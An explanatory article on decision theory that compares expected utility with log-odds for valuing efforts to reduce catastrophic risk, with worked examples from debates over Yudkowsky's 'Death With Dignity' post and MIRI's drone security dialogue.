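# Expected utility and log-odds as guides to catastrophic risk and long-shot strategies

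## Expected utility, log-odds and the question between them

Expected utility and log-odds are two scales for scoring an action that changes the chance of surviving a catastrophe. Expected utility, the standard measure in decision theory, scores the action by how much it adds to the probability of survival, while log-odds score it by the factor by which it multiplies the odds. The scales differ most when survival looks very unlikely. Raising the chance from one in a thousand to two in a thousand adds only 0.001 to the probability of survival but roughly doubles the odds. People who think humanity's prospects are poor have used both scales to argue about what is still worth doing, particularly about long shots, which are strategies that pay off only if something improbable happens. Most of that argument is about the risks of artificial intelligence, though the two measures apply just as well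 to a pandemic or a nuclear war.

### Expected utility with two outcomes

A utility is a number that stands for how good an outcome is. The expected utility of an action is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, with each outcome weighted by its probability. Suppose that only two outcomes matter, survival and catastrophe, and write p for the survival probability, the chance that people avoid the catastrophe. Then

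EU = p × U(survival) + (1 − p) × U(catastrophe)

which is the same as

EU = U(catastrophe) + p × [U(survival) − U(catastrophe)].

The bracket is a constant, the size of the stakes, so expected utility is linear in p. Raising the probability of survival by one percentage point is worth a hundredth of the stakes, whether p goes from 0% to 1% or from 50% to 51%.

*Maximising expected utility follows from self-evident premises?* explains that utility in this sense is unique only up to adding a constant and multiplying by a positive number. We can therefore choose the zero and unit of the scale, as we can for temperature. If we set catastrophe at 0 and survival at 1, expected utility equals p, as long as the action changes nothing else that matters. If the action requires a sacrifice or makes the surviving world worse, the calculation must also include the size of the stakes.

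The usual argument for averaging utilities rests on a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. It assumes that a person's preferences among lotteries, meaning gambles with stated probabilities, satisfy four axioms. The person can compare any two lotteries (completeness). If they prefer A to B and B to C, they prefer A to C (transitivity). If one lottery lies between a better and a worse one, some mixture of the better and the worse is exactly as good as it (continuity). Mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, does not change which one the person prefers (independence). Anyone who satisfies these axioms ranks lotteries by the expected value of some utility function, even if they never calculate it.

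The theorem leaves two gaps that matter for catastrophes. First, it takes the probabilities as given, and an event that can happen only once has no record of past frequencies to supply them. *there are no coherence theorems* contrasts it with a later theorem by the statistician Leonard Savage, which also derives the probabilities from the person's preferences. Like Savage's probabilities, p here is a person's degree of belief. Second, as the same essay points out, neither theorem addresses exploitation, that is, whether a person who breaks the axioms will end up worse off. A way of choosing that no utility function can reproduce must break at least one axiom, but whether that is a mistake needs a separate argument.

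### Odds, log-odds and bits

If the probability of survival is p, the odds of survival are p divided by 1 − p. A probability of 20% gives odds of 0.25, or 1 to 4. The log-odds are the logarithm of the odds, here to base 2, so odds of 1 to 4 give log-odds of −2. One unit on this scale is a bit, and adding a bit doubles the odds. The word comes from information theory. Evidence that is twice as likely if a hypothesis is true as if it is false doubles the odds of that hypothesis, so it counts as one bit in its favour.

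| Survival probability (p) | Odds | Log-odds (bits) | p after one more bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 to 999 | −9.96 | 0.2% |
| 0.2% | 1 to 499 | −8.96 | 0.4% |
| 1% | 1 to 99 | −6.63 | 2.0% |
| 10% | 1 to 9 | −3.17 | 18.2% |
| 40% | 2 to 3 | −0.58 | 57.1% |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 0 | 66.7% |
| 80% | 4 to 1 | +2.00 | 88.9% |
| 99% | 99 to 1 | +6.63 | 99.5% |

Doubling p from 0.1% to 0.2% adds about one bit of log-odds, because at such low values the odds nearly equal the probability. Doubling p from 40% to 80% raises the odds from 2:3 to 4:1, a factor of six, which adds about 2.6 bits. The second gain is larger on both scales, but it is 400 times the first in expected utility (40 percentage points against 0.1) and only about 2.6 times the first in log-odds.

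With slightly different numbers, log-odds and percentage points also rank the gains in opposite orders. Raising p from 0.1% to 0.8% adds about 3.0 bits but only 0.7 percentage points, while raising it from 40% to 80% adds 2.6 bits and 40 percentage points. This reversal depends on comparing gains that start from different values of p. That comparison can arise for someone who divides effort between two separate dangers, or who doesn't know which of several starting points is correct. It doesn't arise for someone choosing what to do about a single catastrophe with a single estimate of p, because every option then starts from the same p.

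Log-odds also range from minus infinity, as p approaches 0, to plus infinity, as p approaches 1, while expected utility stays between 0 and 1. The scale is symmetrical, so going from 99% to 99.9% adds the same 3.3 bits as going from 0.1% to 1%. That makes log-odds sensitive to small changes at the safe end too, where most work on natural disasters and pandemics takes place. Howes (2021), in *Defence from extinction and log-odds*, asked whether there is a natural way to think about extinction probabilities. He began from a model by Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg in which the chance that a disaster causes extinction is a product of conditional probabilities: the chance that the disaster originates, times the chance that it then scales up, and so on. Halving any one factor therefore halves the whole. If the risk of extinction starts at 0.2%, halving any factor moves the odds of survival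 from 499:1 to 999:1, which adds one bit to the log-odds and a tenth of a percentage point to p.

### Where the comparison comes from

The dispute over long shots began at the other end of the scale, where the chance of success is close to zero. Eliezer Yudkowsky is a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on AI alignment, the problem of getting advanced AI to pursue the goals that people intend. On 26 November 2017 MIRI published his dialogue *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*. In it, a computer-security expert discourages an investor in a drone company by saying that chances of success often lie on a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve on which distances are "measured in multiplicative odds, not additive percentage points". On such a curve, a lot of good work on a nearly hopeless project can multiply its odds several times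 and still leave the chance of success close to zero.

Yudkowsky returned to the idea on 1 April 2022, in a post announcing that MIRI had adopted a "Death With Dignity" strategy. He now placed humanity at the bottom of the curve, with a chance of surviving advanced AI that he wrote loosely as 0%. Part of his concern was motivation, since it is hard to keep working to double a negligible chance when the result is still negligible. He proposed that people aim instead for dignity, which he measured in humanity's log-odds of survival. A project that doubles a tiny chance of survival earns one bit of dignity, however tiny the chance was. (Strictly, a bit doubles the odds rather than the probability, but at 0.1% the difference is about a thousandth of a bit.) He allowed that enough such projects could in principle add up to actual survival, but told readers not to expect it. He also argued at some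 length against basing plans on improbable assumptions.

The date left readers unsure how much of this he meant. According to a colleague's explanation, which Yudkowsky read and endorsed, two parts were jokes. One was the title, since believing that doom is likely, or adopting an attitude towards it, is hardly a strategy for an organisation. The other was his answer to the last group of questions in the post, where he half pretends that everything before it was an April Fool's joke. The pessimism and the advice were sincere. The "0%" was a figure of speech for a very low number, and readers continued to disagree about how low.

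MIRI's own researchers did not agree on a single number either. The same colleague had surveyed them about a year before, and the five who replied put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 66%, 70%, 70%, 96% and 98%. Five replies are weak evidence about the organisation as a whole, but they can illustrate the difference between the two scales. One more bit of log-odds would raise the most hopeful respondent's survival probability from 34% to about 51%, and the most pessimistic one's from 2% to about 4%. The gain in dignity is the same for both, but the gain in expected utility is nearly nine times as large for the most hopeful respondent.

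### Three meanings of "maximise log-odds"

*Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, a reply to the post, took Yudkowsky to be claiming that it is right to maximise the log-odds of humanity's survival. (In card games, an out is an unlikely event that would let a losing player win.) The reply granted this for the sake of argument and objected only to the gloomy frame of mind. But "maximise log-odds" can mean at least three things, and the definition in the post does not settle which.

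Log-odds may be only a unit for reporting progress, counted in bits. On this reading, they don't determine what anyone should choose. A reader of the post compared this to measuring wealth in dollars, which doesn't imply that every dollar does its owner the same amount of good. Someone could rate two projects at half a bit and two bits, then choose between them entirely by expected utility.

A stronger reading makes the overall log-odds the objective. The person averages over everything they are unsure of to get a single survival probability, p, then picks the action that gives p the highest log-odds. For any single choice, this ranks the actions the same way as expected utility, because log-odds always rise with p. Their slope with respect to p is 1/(p(1 − p) ln 2), which is positive everywhere between 0 and 1.

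In an invented example of a long shot, the probability of survival is 0.1%. A steady project is certain to raise it to 0.2%. A gamble has a 1% chance of raising it to 50% and otherwise changes nothing, so the overall probability of survival with the gamble is 0.01 × 50% + 0.99 × 0.1%, or about 0.6%. The gamble ranks above the steady project on both expected utility (0.6% against 0.2%) and overall log-odds (−7.4 against −9.0 bits). Taking the logarithm changes the size of the gamble's lead but not the ranking.

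The size of a gain matters once a person weighs it against something else. Someone who would pay a fixed price per bit would pay as much to move p from 0.1% to 0.2% as to move it from 50% to 67%, and no one whose utility is linear in p would do that. Overall log-odds and expected utility agree on which action to choose among those that cost the same, but not on how much an action is worth.

The remaining reading makes expected log-odds the objective. Someone who does not know how hard a problem is can imagine several possible worlds, each with its own survival probability. They calculate the log-odds within each world, then average them, weighting each world by how likely it is. Suppose there are two equally likely worlds, with survival probabilities of 1% and 50%. Averaging the probabilities first gives an overall survival probability of 25.5%, with log-odds of about −1.5. Taking the log-odds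 first gives −6.6 and 0, which average to −3.3, equivalent to a survival probability of about 9%.

A different score can still lead to the same decision, as it does with the overall log-odds. The open questions are whether using any of these readings would ever lead to an action that expected utility would rule out and, if so, which of the two approaches rates long shots more highly.

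## How effort changes the chance of survival

Counting progress in bits makes most sense if a given amount of work adds about the same number of bits whatever the starting odds. Yudkowsky assumed this in a dialogue that MIRI published in 2017, where his security expert asserts, without a derivation, that chances of success often lie on a logistic curve. A simple model of how work turns into success produces this curve and makes it easier to see when the curve would be wrong.

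### A threshold model

Suppose that surviving a catastrophe depends on doing some piece of work well enough, such as making a vaccine that blocks enough infections to stop an epidemic. Let t be the threshold quality that the work needs. The people doing the work can't control exactly how well it turns out, so the quality they achieve, Q, is uncertain. They can raise its mean, m, through effort, and they survive if Q is higher than t. One of the replies to Yudkowsky's 2022 post set out this model, with alignment research as the work.

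The model gives the logistic success curve if Q follows a logistic distribution. This is a bell-shaped distribution much like the normal one, with somewhat fatter tails, and a scale parameter, s, sets how widely it spreads. The chance that Q exceeds the threshold is then

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(m − t)/s))

and the chance that it falls short is

1 − p = 1 / (1 + e^((m − t)/s)).

Dividing one by the other gives the odds of survival:

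p / (1 − p) = e^((m − t)/s).

Taking the logarithm to base 2 gives

log-odds = (m − t) / (s ln 2) bits.

The log-odds are linear in m, so if each unit of effort raises m by the same amount, each unit also adds the same number of bits. The threshold affects only how many bits people start with. When the result depends mostly on luck, the spread s is large and the same effort adds fewer bits.

The uncertainty can also be about the threshold. People may know quite well how good their work will be but have little idea how good it needs to be, which is natural when no one has solved the problem before. The formulas stay the same as long as the difference between Q and t follows a logistic distribution.

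Expected utility depends on p itself, and the gain in p from a little more effort is far from constant. Differentiating the formula for p gives

dp/dm = p(1 − p) / s.

The product p(1 − p) peaks at 0.25, when p is 50%, and falls towards zero as p approaches 0% or 100%. It is about 0.01 at 1% and about 0.001 at 0.1%. The same small effort therefore adds about 25 times as much to the survival probability at 50% as at 1%, and about 250 times as much as at 0.1%. Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that he had worked hardest when humanity's chances seemed to be around 50%, because the survival curve is steepest there.

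Howes wanted a scale on which people should be willing to spend the same resources on each step, wherever the step begins, and he was unsure whether log-odds met this standard. In the threshold model, they only partly meet it, because each bit takes the same effort but a bit gained near a 50% chance of survival adds far more expected utility than one gained near zero.

### The drone company

The 2017 dialogue shows how large this difference can be. Amber has invested in a company that builds drones to buy and sell goods in countries with poor markets. Its head, Mr Topaz, is not worried that people might trick the drones into giving money away. Amber argues that raising the chance of secure drones from 0% to 10% would greatly benefit people in those countries. Coral, the security expert, replies that hard work does not add ten percentage points to the chance of success of a project like this.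 She puts the odds against success at 1,000,000 to 1, and guesses that some very tactful advice might improve them to 200,000 to 1.

A fivefold improvement in the odds adds 2.3 bits and raises the probability of success from 0.0001% to 0.0005%, a gain of 0.0004 percentage points. Coral contrasts this with a project that starts with a 15% chance, where she thinks it could make a lot of sense to look for ways to reach 30% or 80%. Going from 15% to 30% adds only 1.3 bits but 15 percentage points, which is 37,500 times the gain from advising Mr Topaz. The same fivefold improvement in the odds would take that project from 15% to 47%.

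Repeating the improvement traces out the whole curve:

| Fivefold improvements | Odds of success | Probability of success |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1,000,000 | 0.0001% |
| 1 | 1 to 200,000 | 0.0005% |
| 3 | 1 to 8,000 | 0.012% |
| 6 | 1 to 64 | 1.5% |
| 7 | 1 to 12.8 | 7.2% |
| 8 | 1 to 2.56 | 28% |
| 9 | 1.95 to 1 | 66% |
| 10 | 9.8 to 1 | 91% |

Reaching Amber's 10% would take just over seven of these improvements. The first six add a total of 1.5 percentage points, while the next three add about 65.

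Early improvements can be worth as much as later ones. If nine groups are each going to make one improvement, removing any one of the nine lowers the probability of survival from 66% to 28%, regardless of which group started first. The p in p(1 − p) should therefore account for the effort that everyone else is going to make. Coral sees no source for the other eight improvements, so the tiny figure is the right one for her own advice.

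Amber also considers persuading investors to fund a safer competitor. Coral warns, later in the MIRI dialogue, that Mr Topaz might then rush his product to market, and that his chance of making it secure could fall by a factor of ten. For his company alone that is a loss of 3.3 bits, more than the tactful advice would have gained, though it amounts to only 0.00009 percentage points. If the competitor had even a 0.01% chance of getting secure drones to market first, the overall chance of success would be about a hundred times higher than before, despite the damage to Mr Topaz's project. Adding up the bits that each project gains or loses would therefore give the wrong answer. The bits have to come from the overall probability. (Coral doubts that the competitor would have even that much of a chance, because ordinary investors would put someone just like Mr Topaz in charge of it.)

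### Comparing estimates of progress

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher whose plans Yudkowsky had dismissed in the 2022 post, disagreed with most of its factual claims but liked the idea of valuing actions in log-odds. One reason was that people with very different views of the danger could use log-odds to talk to each other. Suppose Yudkowsky puts the risk of catastrophe at 99% and Christiano puts it at 20%. Researchers then make a breakthrough on a problem that both consider extremely important. Christiano's example was a practical way to make sense of the alien knowledge that an AI model has about the world. His estimate of the risk might fall from 20% to 10%, and Yudkowsky's from 99% to 98%.

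In percentage points, the breakthrough looks ten times as valuable to Christiano as to Yudkowsky. The gap is even wider as a share of the remaining risk, because Christiano thinks the risk has halved and Yudkowsky thinks it has fallen by about 1%. In log-odds of survival, the gains are similar, at 1.2 bits for Christiano and 1.0 for Yudkowsky. Christiano concluded that people were confusing how much a piece of work helps to solve the problem with how likely everyone is to die anyway. He thought they mostly disagreed about the second.

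The threshold model supports him here. Two people who agree on how far some research has moved m and on how widely Q varies will agree on the number of bits, even if they disagree completely about t and therefore about p. Another reader illustrated this with survivors of a plane crash swimming west towards the shore. The optimist thinks land is just over the horizon and the pessimist thinks it is a thousand miles away, but they can agree on how far they have swum.

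Another illustration is a combination lock in the dark, where no one can see how many dials it has. Learning that the first digit is 3 rules out nine of the ten possibilities for that dial, which provides log₂ 10, or about 3.32 bits. Two people can agree on this progress but disagree about how much remains. Someone who believes the lock has three dials thinks about 6.6 bits remain, while someone who believes it has ten thinks about 29.9 bits remain.

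These explanations answered a reader who did not see what log-odds added. The reader wrote that calculating with them might help if people had precise probabilities, but that no argument about the chances of success had seemed rigorous enough for that. The reader found the answers useful, but the worry about precision is serious when p is small. If Yudkowsky's estimate of the risk had fallen from 99% to 98.5%, instead of to 98%, his gain would have been 0.6 bits, and a fall to 97% would have made it 1.6. Few people could say which of these figures best describes their beliefs, so the close match between 1.2 and 1.0 depends a good deal on the round numbers in the example.

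The person who proposed the lock had a better defence, which was that people can estimate the bits directly. Judging what one piece of evidence means can be easier than estimating an absolute probability, because it doesn't involve everything else a person believes. Someone might be fairly confident that a breakthrough doubles the odds of survival but have no idea whether those odds were 1 to 50 or 1 to 5,000 beforehand. Estimating bits this way helps people compare two pieces of research, but they still need p to work out how much either is worth in expected utility.

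### Thinner and fatter tails

The constant number of bits per unit of effort comes entirely from assuming a logistic distribution, and there is no strong reason to expect that distribution. Howes found that statisticians seem to use log-odds mostly because they are mathematically convenient. He quotes Paul Allison, who writes on statistical methods, warning that this convenience does not make log-odds a more realistic description of the world.

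Other distributions also give S-shaped success curves. These look similar in the middle but differ greatly near the bottom, which is the part that matters for people who think survival is unlikely. The table below compares the logistic distribution with the normal distribution, which has thinner tails, and the Cauchy distribution, which has much fatter ones. On each curve, one unit of effort is the shortfall from the threshold that leaves a 25% chance of success. Each cell gives the probability of success and, in brackets, the log-odds that one more unit of effort would add.

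| Units short of the threshold | Logistic | Normal | Cauchy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.14% (1.6 bits) | 0.0026% (3.8 bits) | 5.3% (0.27 bits) |
| 4 | 1.2% (1.6 bits) | 0.35% (2.7 bits) | 7.8% (0.43 bits) |
| 2 | 10% (1.6 bits) | 8.9% (1.8 bits) | 15% (0.95 bits) |
| 1 | 25% (1.6 bits) | 25% (1.6 bits) | 25% (1.6 bits) |

People far below the threshold gain more bits per unit than people close to it on the normal curve, but fewer on the Cauchy curve. The number of bits can mislead readers who don't also see the probability, because six units below the threshold, the gain on the normal curve is the largest in bits but the smallest in percentage points.

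People usually argue from an estimate of p rather than a known distance to a threshold, so it also makes sense to start all three curves at the same probability. If the chance of survival is 0.1%, one more unit of effort raises it to 0.3% on the logistic curve, 0.8% on the normal curve and 0.1003% on the Cauchy curve. On the Cauchy curve, a 0.1% chance means that people are more than 300 units short of the threshold, so one more unit makes almost no difference.

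There are arguments for both thin and fat tails. If the quality of the work is the sum of many small, independent contributions, its distribution should be roughly normal, with thin tails. But people who face an unprecedented problem don't know how widely the results might vary, and averaging over normal distributions with different spreads gives fatter tails than any single one has. A very low estimate of p may then mostly reflect the chance that they have misunderstood the problem. Ordinary effort would add few bits in that case, because it does little to change whether they have misunderstood it. Past results cannot show which kind of tail applies to a catastrophe that can happen only once.

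Even if the curve is logistic for each possible threshold, uncertainty about the threshold can make effort add less to the overall log-odds than it adds in each world. In the earlier example, two equally likely worlds have survival probabilities of 1% and 50%, so the overall probability is 25.5%. Effort that adds one bit to the log-odds in each world raises these probabilities to about 2% and 67%, and the overall probability to 34.3%. This adds only 0.6 bits to the overall log-odds.

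### When several things must all go right

The threshold model has a single threshold, but people may have to cross several. In the MIRI dialogue, Amber would need to find a leader with a rare talent for security and put that person fully in charge. She would also need a large enough resource advantage to beat an insecure product to market, since Coral expects security to lengthen development by at least two years or 50%, whichever is less.

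If success requires several conditions, its probability is the product of theirs:

p = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × …

where each factor is the probability of one condition, given that the earlier ones hold. Logarithms turn products into sums, so log p is the sum of the logarithms of the separate probabilities. Log-odds do not add up in this way. Raising the log-odds of one condition by a bit multiplies the overall p by 2/(1 + pᵢ), where pᵢ is the probability that the condition started with. For a condition that starts at 1%, this nearly doubles the chance of success. For a condition that starts at 90%, it raises the chance of success by only about 5%. When p is small, that is worth about 0.07 bits overall.

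Working on only one condition also limits how high p can go. Suppose Amber has a 1% chance of finding the right leader and a 10% chance of raising enough money, so that p is 0.1%. More fundraising might raise the 10% to 50%, which makes p 0.5%, or to 90%, which makes it 0.9%. But p cannot exceed 1% unless she also improves her chance of finding the right leader. On a logistic curve, by contrast, enough effort will bring p arbitrarily close to 100%.

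When a probability p is small, its log-odds are close to its logarithm, because log-odds equal log p minus log(1 − p), and log(1 − p) is close to zero. Howes used this to show that the log-odds of extinction are approximately the sum of the logarithms of its separate factors, as long as extinction is unlikely. The same is true of survival when survival is unlikely. The two measures differ by 0.001 bits when p is 0.1%, by 0.15 bits when it is 10% and by a full bit when it is 50%. So someone who starts from a 0.1% chance of survival gains about one bit by doubling the probability of any one necessary condition.

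Howes also wrote a fuller model with several independent dangers, each with several layers of defence. Humanity must survive every danger, and a danger causes extinction only if all its layers fail. The formula has products inside products, so taking a logarithm doesn't turn it into a simple sum. He doubted that working out how much each layer contributes to the total would be useful.

The combination lock is a problem of this sort because every digit has to be right. On a lock with two dials, learning the first digit raises the chance of a correct guess from 1% to 10%, and learning the second raises it from 10% to 100%. Each digit adds 3.32 bits of log-probability. In log-odds, the first digit adds 3.46 bits and the second adds infinitely many. If each digit should count as equal progress, the right measure is log-probability, which log-odds only approximate.

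Necessary conditions also weaken Christiano's argument. Suppose a breakthrough guarantees a necessary condition for survival that an optimist and a pessimist both thought 90% likely. Each then divides their survival probability by 0.9. The optimist's probability rises from 80% to 89%, a gain of one bit in log-odds, while the pessimist's rises from 1% to 1.1%, a gain of 0.15 bits. Their gains in log-odds differ by a factor of more than six, although they agree about what the breakthrough achieved. Their gains in log-probability are the same, at 0.15 bits each. Whether log-odds let people compare their estimates of progress thus depends on whether they think of survival as one problem of unknown difficulty or as a list of things that must all go right.

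### Contests with an opponent

Economists have studied a similar relation between effort and success in lawsuits, lobbying and wars. They use contest success functions, which are formulas for each side's chance of winning, given what the sides spend. Gordon Tullock's *Efficient Rent Seeking* (1980) is about people who spend money to win a prize such as a government favour. If one side spends x and the other spends y, Tullock's formula gives the first side a chance of

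p = x^r / (x^r + y^r)

where r measures how decisive spending is. The odds are (x/y)^r, so the log-odds are r × log₂(x/y). They are linear in the logarithm of effort. Doubling x always adds r bits, whether it means going from one unit to two or from a hundred to two hundred.

Jack Hirshleifer's *Conflict and Rent-Seeking Success Functions* (1989) compared this formula, which depends on the ratio of the two efforts, with one that depends on the difference:

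p = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(x − y))).

This is the logistic success curve again, with the opponent's effort as the threshold. The log-odds are linear in effort itself, and k sets how many bits each unit adds. Hirshleifer thought this formula fitted military experience better than the ratio formula, because each extra unit of effort brings a larger gain than the last until the two sides are equal. He also thought the ratio formula had a serious flaw, because it makes a side that makes no effort certain to lose to a side that makes any, so neither surrender nor mutual peace can be a stable outcome.

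The threshold model gives Hirshleifer's formula if each extra researcher improves the expected quality of the work by the same amount, and Tullock's if each doubling of the number of researchers does. The second assumption is plausible wherever the best ideas are pursued first and the best people join first.

The choice of formula matters a great deal when the chance of winning is low. Under Tullock's formula with r equal to 1 and an opponent who spends 999 units, spending one unit gives a 0.1% chance of winning. Ten units give 1%, 100 give 9% and 999 give 50%. Each unit adds slightly less than the one before, so the curve is steepest at the start. Under Hirshleifer's formula, a side with a 0.1% chance gains very little from each unit until it has nearly caught up. Tullock's curve is also S-shaped if r is greater than 1, and with r equal to 2, each unit adds more than the one before until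 p reaches 25%. So a low chance of success does not by itself show that a little more effort will add almost nothing to p.

Both formulas take the opponent's effort as fixed. That is reasonable for an asteroid, but a rival company may spend more once it notices a competitor. The gain disappears under Tullock's formula if the rival increases its spending in the same proportion, and under Hirshleifer's if the rival increases it by the same amount.

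## Averaging log-odds over uncertain survival chances

Maximising expected log-odds means choosing the action with the highest average log-odds of survival across the possible worlds. A commenter on Yudkowsky's 2022 post thought this was a bad objective because it can favour an action that leaves people less likely to survive.

The reader compared a flat 0.5% chance of survival with a lottery. The lottery is equally likely to leave people with a survival probability of 0.1% or 1%, so their overall survival probability is 0.55%, which is better than 0.5%. But the log-odds are −9.96 bits at 0.1% and −6.63 bits at 1%. These average to −8.30, which is also the score of a flat survival probability of about 0.32%. The flat 0.5% scores −7.64, so anyone maximising expected log-odds would choose it and give up a better chance of surviving. (The reader took logarithms of the probabilities rather than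 the odds, which makes almost no difference when they are this low.)

### Two urns or one

The reader's lottery is like drawing a ball from one of two urns, each holding 1,000 balls. One urn has a single winning ball and the other has ten. A coin toss decides the urn, and people survive if the ball is a winner. All 2,000 balls have the same chance of being drawn and 11 of them win, so the chance of survival is 0.55%. Pouring both urns into one large urn would not change that. The flat 0.5% is like a large urn with only 10 winning balls.

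The 11 winning balls score −8.30 when they are split between two urns and −7.50 when they are in one. Ten winning balls in the large urn score −7.64. A person who ranks options by expected log-odds therefore prefers ten winners in one urn to eleven split between two, but would prefer the eleven if someone first mixed them together in one urn.

In decision theory, the assumption that mixing makes no difference is called the reduction of compound lotteries. A compound lottery is one whose prizes are tickets for further lotteries. Someone who accepts the assumption values a compound lottery exactly as they would a single lottery with the same final probabilities.

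Reduction is easy to confuse with independence, which is a separate axiom of von Neumann and Morgenstern's. Independence says that mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, doesn't change which of the two a person prefers. The argument for it is that the choice between the mixtures matters only if the third lottery doesn't come up, and in that case the person gets one of the two lotteries they have already compared. Some theories, including risk-weighted expected utility, reject independence on purpose.

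Expected log-odds satisfy independence if each urn counts as a prize in its own right. With a fair coin, the score is

½ × log-odds(p₁) + ½ × log-odds(p₂)

so replacing the 0.1% urn with a 0.2% urn adds half a bit whatever the other urn contains. The assumption they break is reduction. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem needs both assumptions, though its usual statement doesn't list reduction as an axiom. It builds reduction in by treating a lottery as nothing more than a list of outcomes and their final probabilities. If survival and catastrophe are the only outcomes, the list contains only one independent number, p. Someone who accepts both assumptions and would rather survive must then rank lotteries by p.

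### The change at one half

Averaging the log-odds gives a different answer from averaging the probabilities because the log-odds curve bends. Its second derivative is

d²/dp² log₂(p/(1 − p)) = (2p − 1) / (p²(1 − p)² ln 2)

which is negative when p is below one half and positive when p is above it. Below one half the curve is therefore concave, and the average of two points on it lies under the curve. Uncertainty about p lowers the score there. Above one half the curve is convex, and uncertainty about p raises the score.

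The reader was right that expected log-odds penalise uncertainty in the 0.1% and 1% example, but wrongly explained this by saying that the logarithm is convex. The logarithm is concave everywhere, so someone who averaged log-probabilities would dislike uncertainty about p at every level, whereas someone who averages log-odds dislikes it when survival is unlikely and likes it when survival is likely.

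The table compares the reader's example with an invented one at the safe end of the scale. The last column gives the flat survival probability whose log-odds equal the option's expected log-odds.

| Option | Overall survival probability | Overall log-odds (bits) | Expected log-odds (bits) | Equivalent flat probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal chances of 0.1% and 1% | 0.55% | −7.50 | −8.30 | 0.32% |
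| Flat 0.5% | 0.5% | −7.64 | −7.64 | 0.5% |
| Equal chances of 90% and 99.9% | 94.95% | +4.23 | +6.57 | 98.96% |
| Flat 96% | 96% | +4.58 | +4.58 | 96% |

Someone maximising expected log-odds would prefer a lottery with equal chances of a 90% or a 99.9% survival probability to a fixed survival probability of 96%, although the lottery raises the risk of catastrophe from 4% to about 5%. They would even prefer it to a fixed 98.9%, where the risk is only 1.1%, because the very high log-odds at 99.9% outweigh the 10% risk of catastrophe in the other outcome.

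When two survival probabilities are equally likely, uncertainty between them lowers the score if their average is below 50% and raises it if their average is above 50%. This holds even if one of the two probabilities is on the other side of 50% from the average.

### Paying to stay ignorant

The reader also pointed out that this objective could lead people to avoid learning facts that bear on their survival. Suppose they don't know which half of the first lottery is real. Their survival probability is 0.55%, so their log-odds are −7.50. If they find out, their log-odds will be either −9.96 or −6.63, which average −8.30. Finding out lowers their log-odds by 0.8 bits on average, even if it doesn't change what anyone does. Someone who wanted to avoid that loss would accept a cut in their survival probability from 0.55% to 0.33%.

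They would refuse useful knowledge as well. Suppose there are two plans and the problem is equally likely to be hard or easy:

| Plan | Survival if the problem is hard | Survival if it is easy | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| General plan | 0.1% | 1% | 0.55% |
| Specialised plan | 0.2% | 0.5% | 0.35% |
| Find out first, then choose | 0.2% | 1% | 0.6% |

People who can't find out whether the problem is hard should use the general plan. Those who can find out should switch to the specialised plan if it is hard, which raises their overall survival probability to 0.6%. But their average log-odds after finding out are −7.80, which is worse than the −7.50 without finding out, so someone maximising expected log-odds would choose not to find out.

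The reader called the objective incoherent because it conflicts with von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. That conflict doesn't by itself make the objective a mistake. But for anyone who wants to survive, staying ignorant here is what *There Are No Coherence Theorems* calls a dominated strategy, one that people have reason to regret because a better one was available. It halves their chance of survival if the problem is hard and gains them nothing if it is easy.

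Turning down free information never raises expected utility. The statistician I. J. Good published a proof in 1967. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces the idea to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by Hosiasson on why people prefer probabilities that take more data into account.

The proof is short when survival is all that matters. Let e stand for a possible result of an observation, and let p(a | e) be the survival probability if people take action a and the result is e. People who act without looking have to choose one action for every result. The best they can achieve is

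max over a of Σ P(e) × p(a | e).

People who look first can choose the best action for each result, and achieve

Σ P(e) × max over a of p(a | e).

Looking first can't do worse, because people could ignore what they saw and take the action they would have taken anyway. It does better whenever some possible result would make another action strictly better. In the example, acting without looking gives 0.55% and looking first gives 0.6%.

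The proof requires the survival probability before an observation to equal the weighted average of the survival probabilities after it, and log-odds don't average this way. If people make an observation and ignore the result, they are just as likely to survive as before, but their log-odds fall on average.

Good's proof assumes that people learn the result for certain and then update their other beliefs by conditionalization, the standard rule for doing so. Research on an unprecedented danger seldom gives such clear results. *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* (Graves, 1989) extends Good's proof to evidence that shifts a person's probabilities without making anything certain.

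Other assumptions are harder to relax. *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* calls the general claim that an informed decision is always at least as good "clearly false", and examines the assumptions behind the proof. One is that looking for information does not affect whether an action succeeds. If researchers would give up on learning that a problem is hard, finding out how hard it is could lower the survival probability. Expected utility can then recommend not looking, but only because looking does real harm.

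People may also be unable to say more about a survival probability than that it lies, for example, between 0.01% and 1%. *Can free evidence be bad?* finds that Good's theorem does not extend to such imprecise beliefs, at least under the plausible theories so far proposed for acting on them. The theorem is therefore weaker support for someone who has only a rough idea of p. It still counts against maximising expected log-odds, because people who do so turn down free information even when they know every probability exactly.

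At the safe end they have the opposite problem and will accept more risk to get useless information. Suppose again that the chance of survival is equally likely to be 90% or 99.9%, and that a test would show which is real but double the risk of catastrophe in either case, lowering the chances to 80% and 99.8%. Taking the test would raise their average log-odds from 4.23 to 5.48 but cut their overall survival probability from 94.95% to 89.9%.

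### What counts as a separate world

People can keep expected log-odds without this aversion to learning if they list the possible worlds in advance and average the log-odds over that list, whether or not they know which world they are in. In the example with two plans, staying ignorant then scores −8.30 and finding out first scores −7.80, so they would choose to find out. But they would still prefer the flat 0.5% to the lottery, and their choices would now depend on how they had drawn up the list.

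Suppose someone notices that the flat 0.5% covers two equally likely possibilities, with survival probabilities of 0.1% and 0.9%. The overall probability is still 0.5%. But if each possibility now counts as a separate world, the score drops from −7.64 to −8.37, just below the −8.30 of the reader's lottery. The preference has reversed because the person described the same prospect in more detail.

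The problem gets worse if the worlds are described in still more detail. A complete description of a world would include whether people survive in it, so p would be 0 or 1 and the log-odds would be minus or plus infinity. If at least one world on the list has a survival probability of zero and none has a survival probability of one, the average is minus infinity for every plan that can't change this, so those plans tie. If the list also includes a world with a survival probability of one, the average is undefined.

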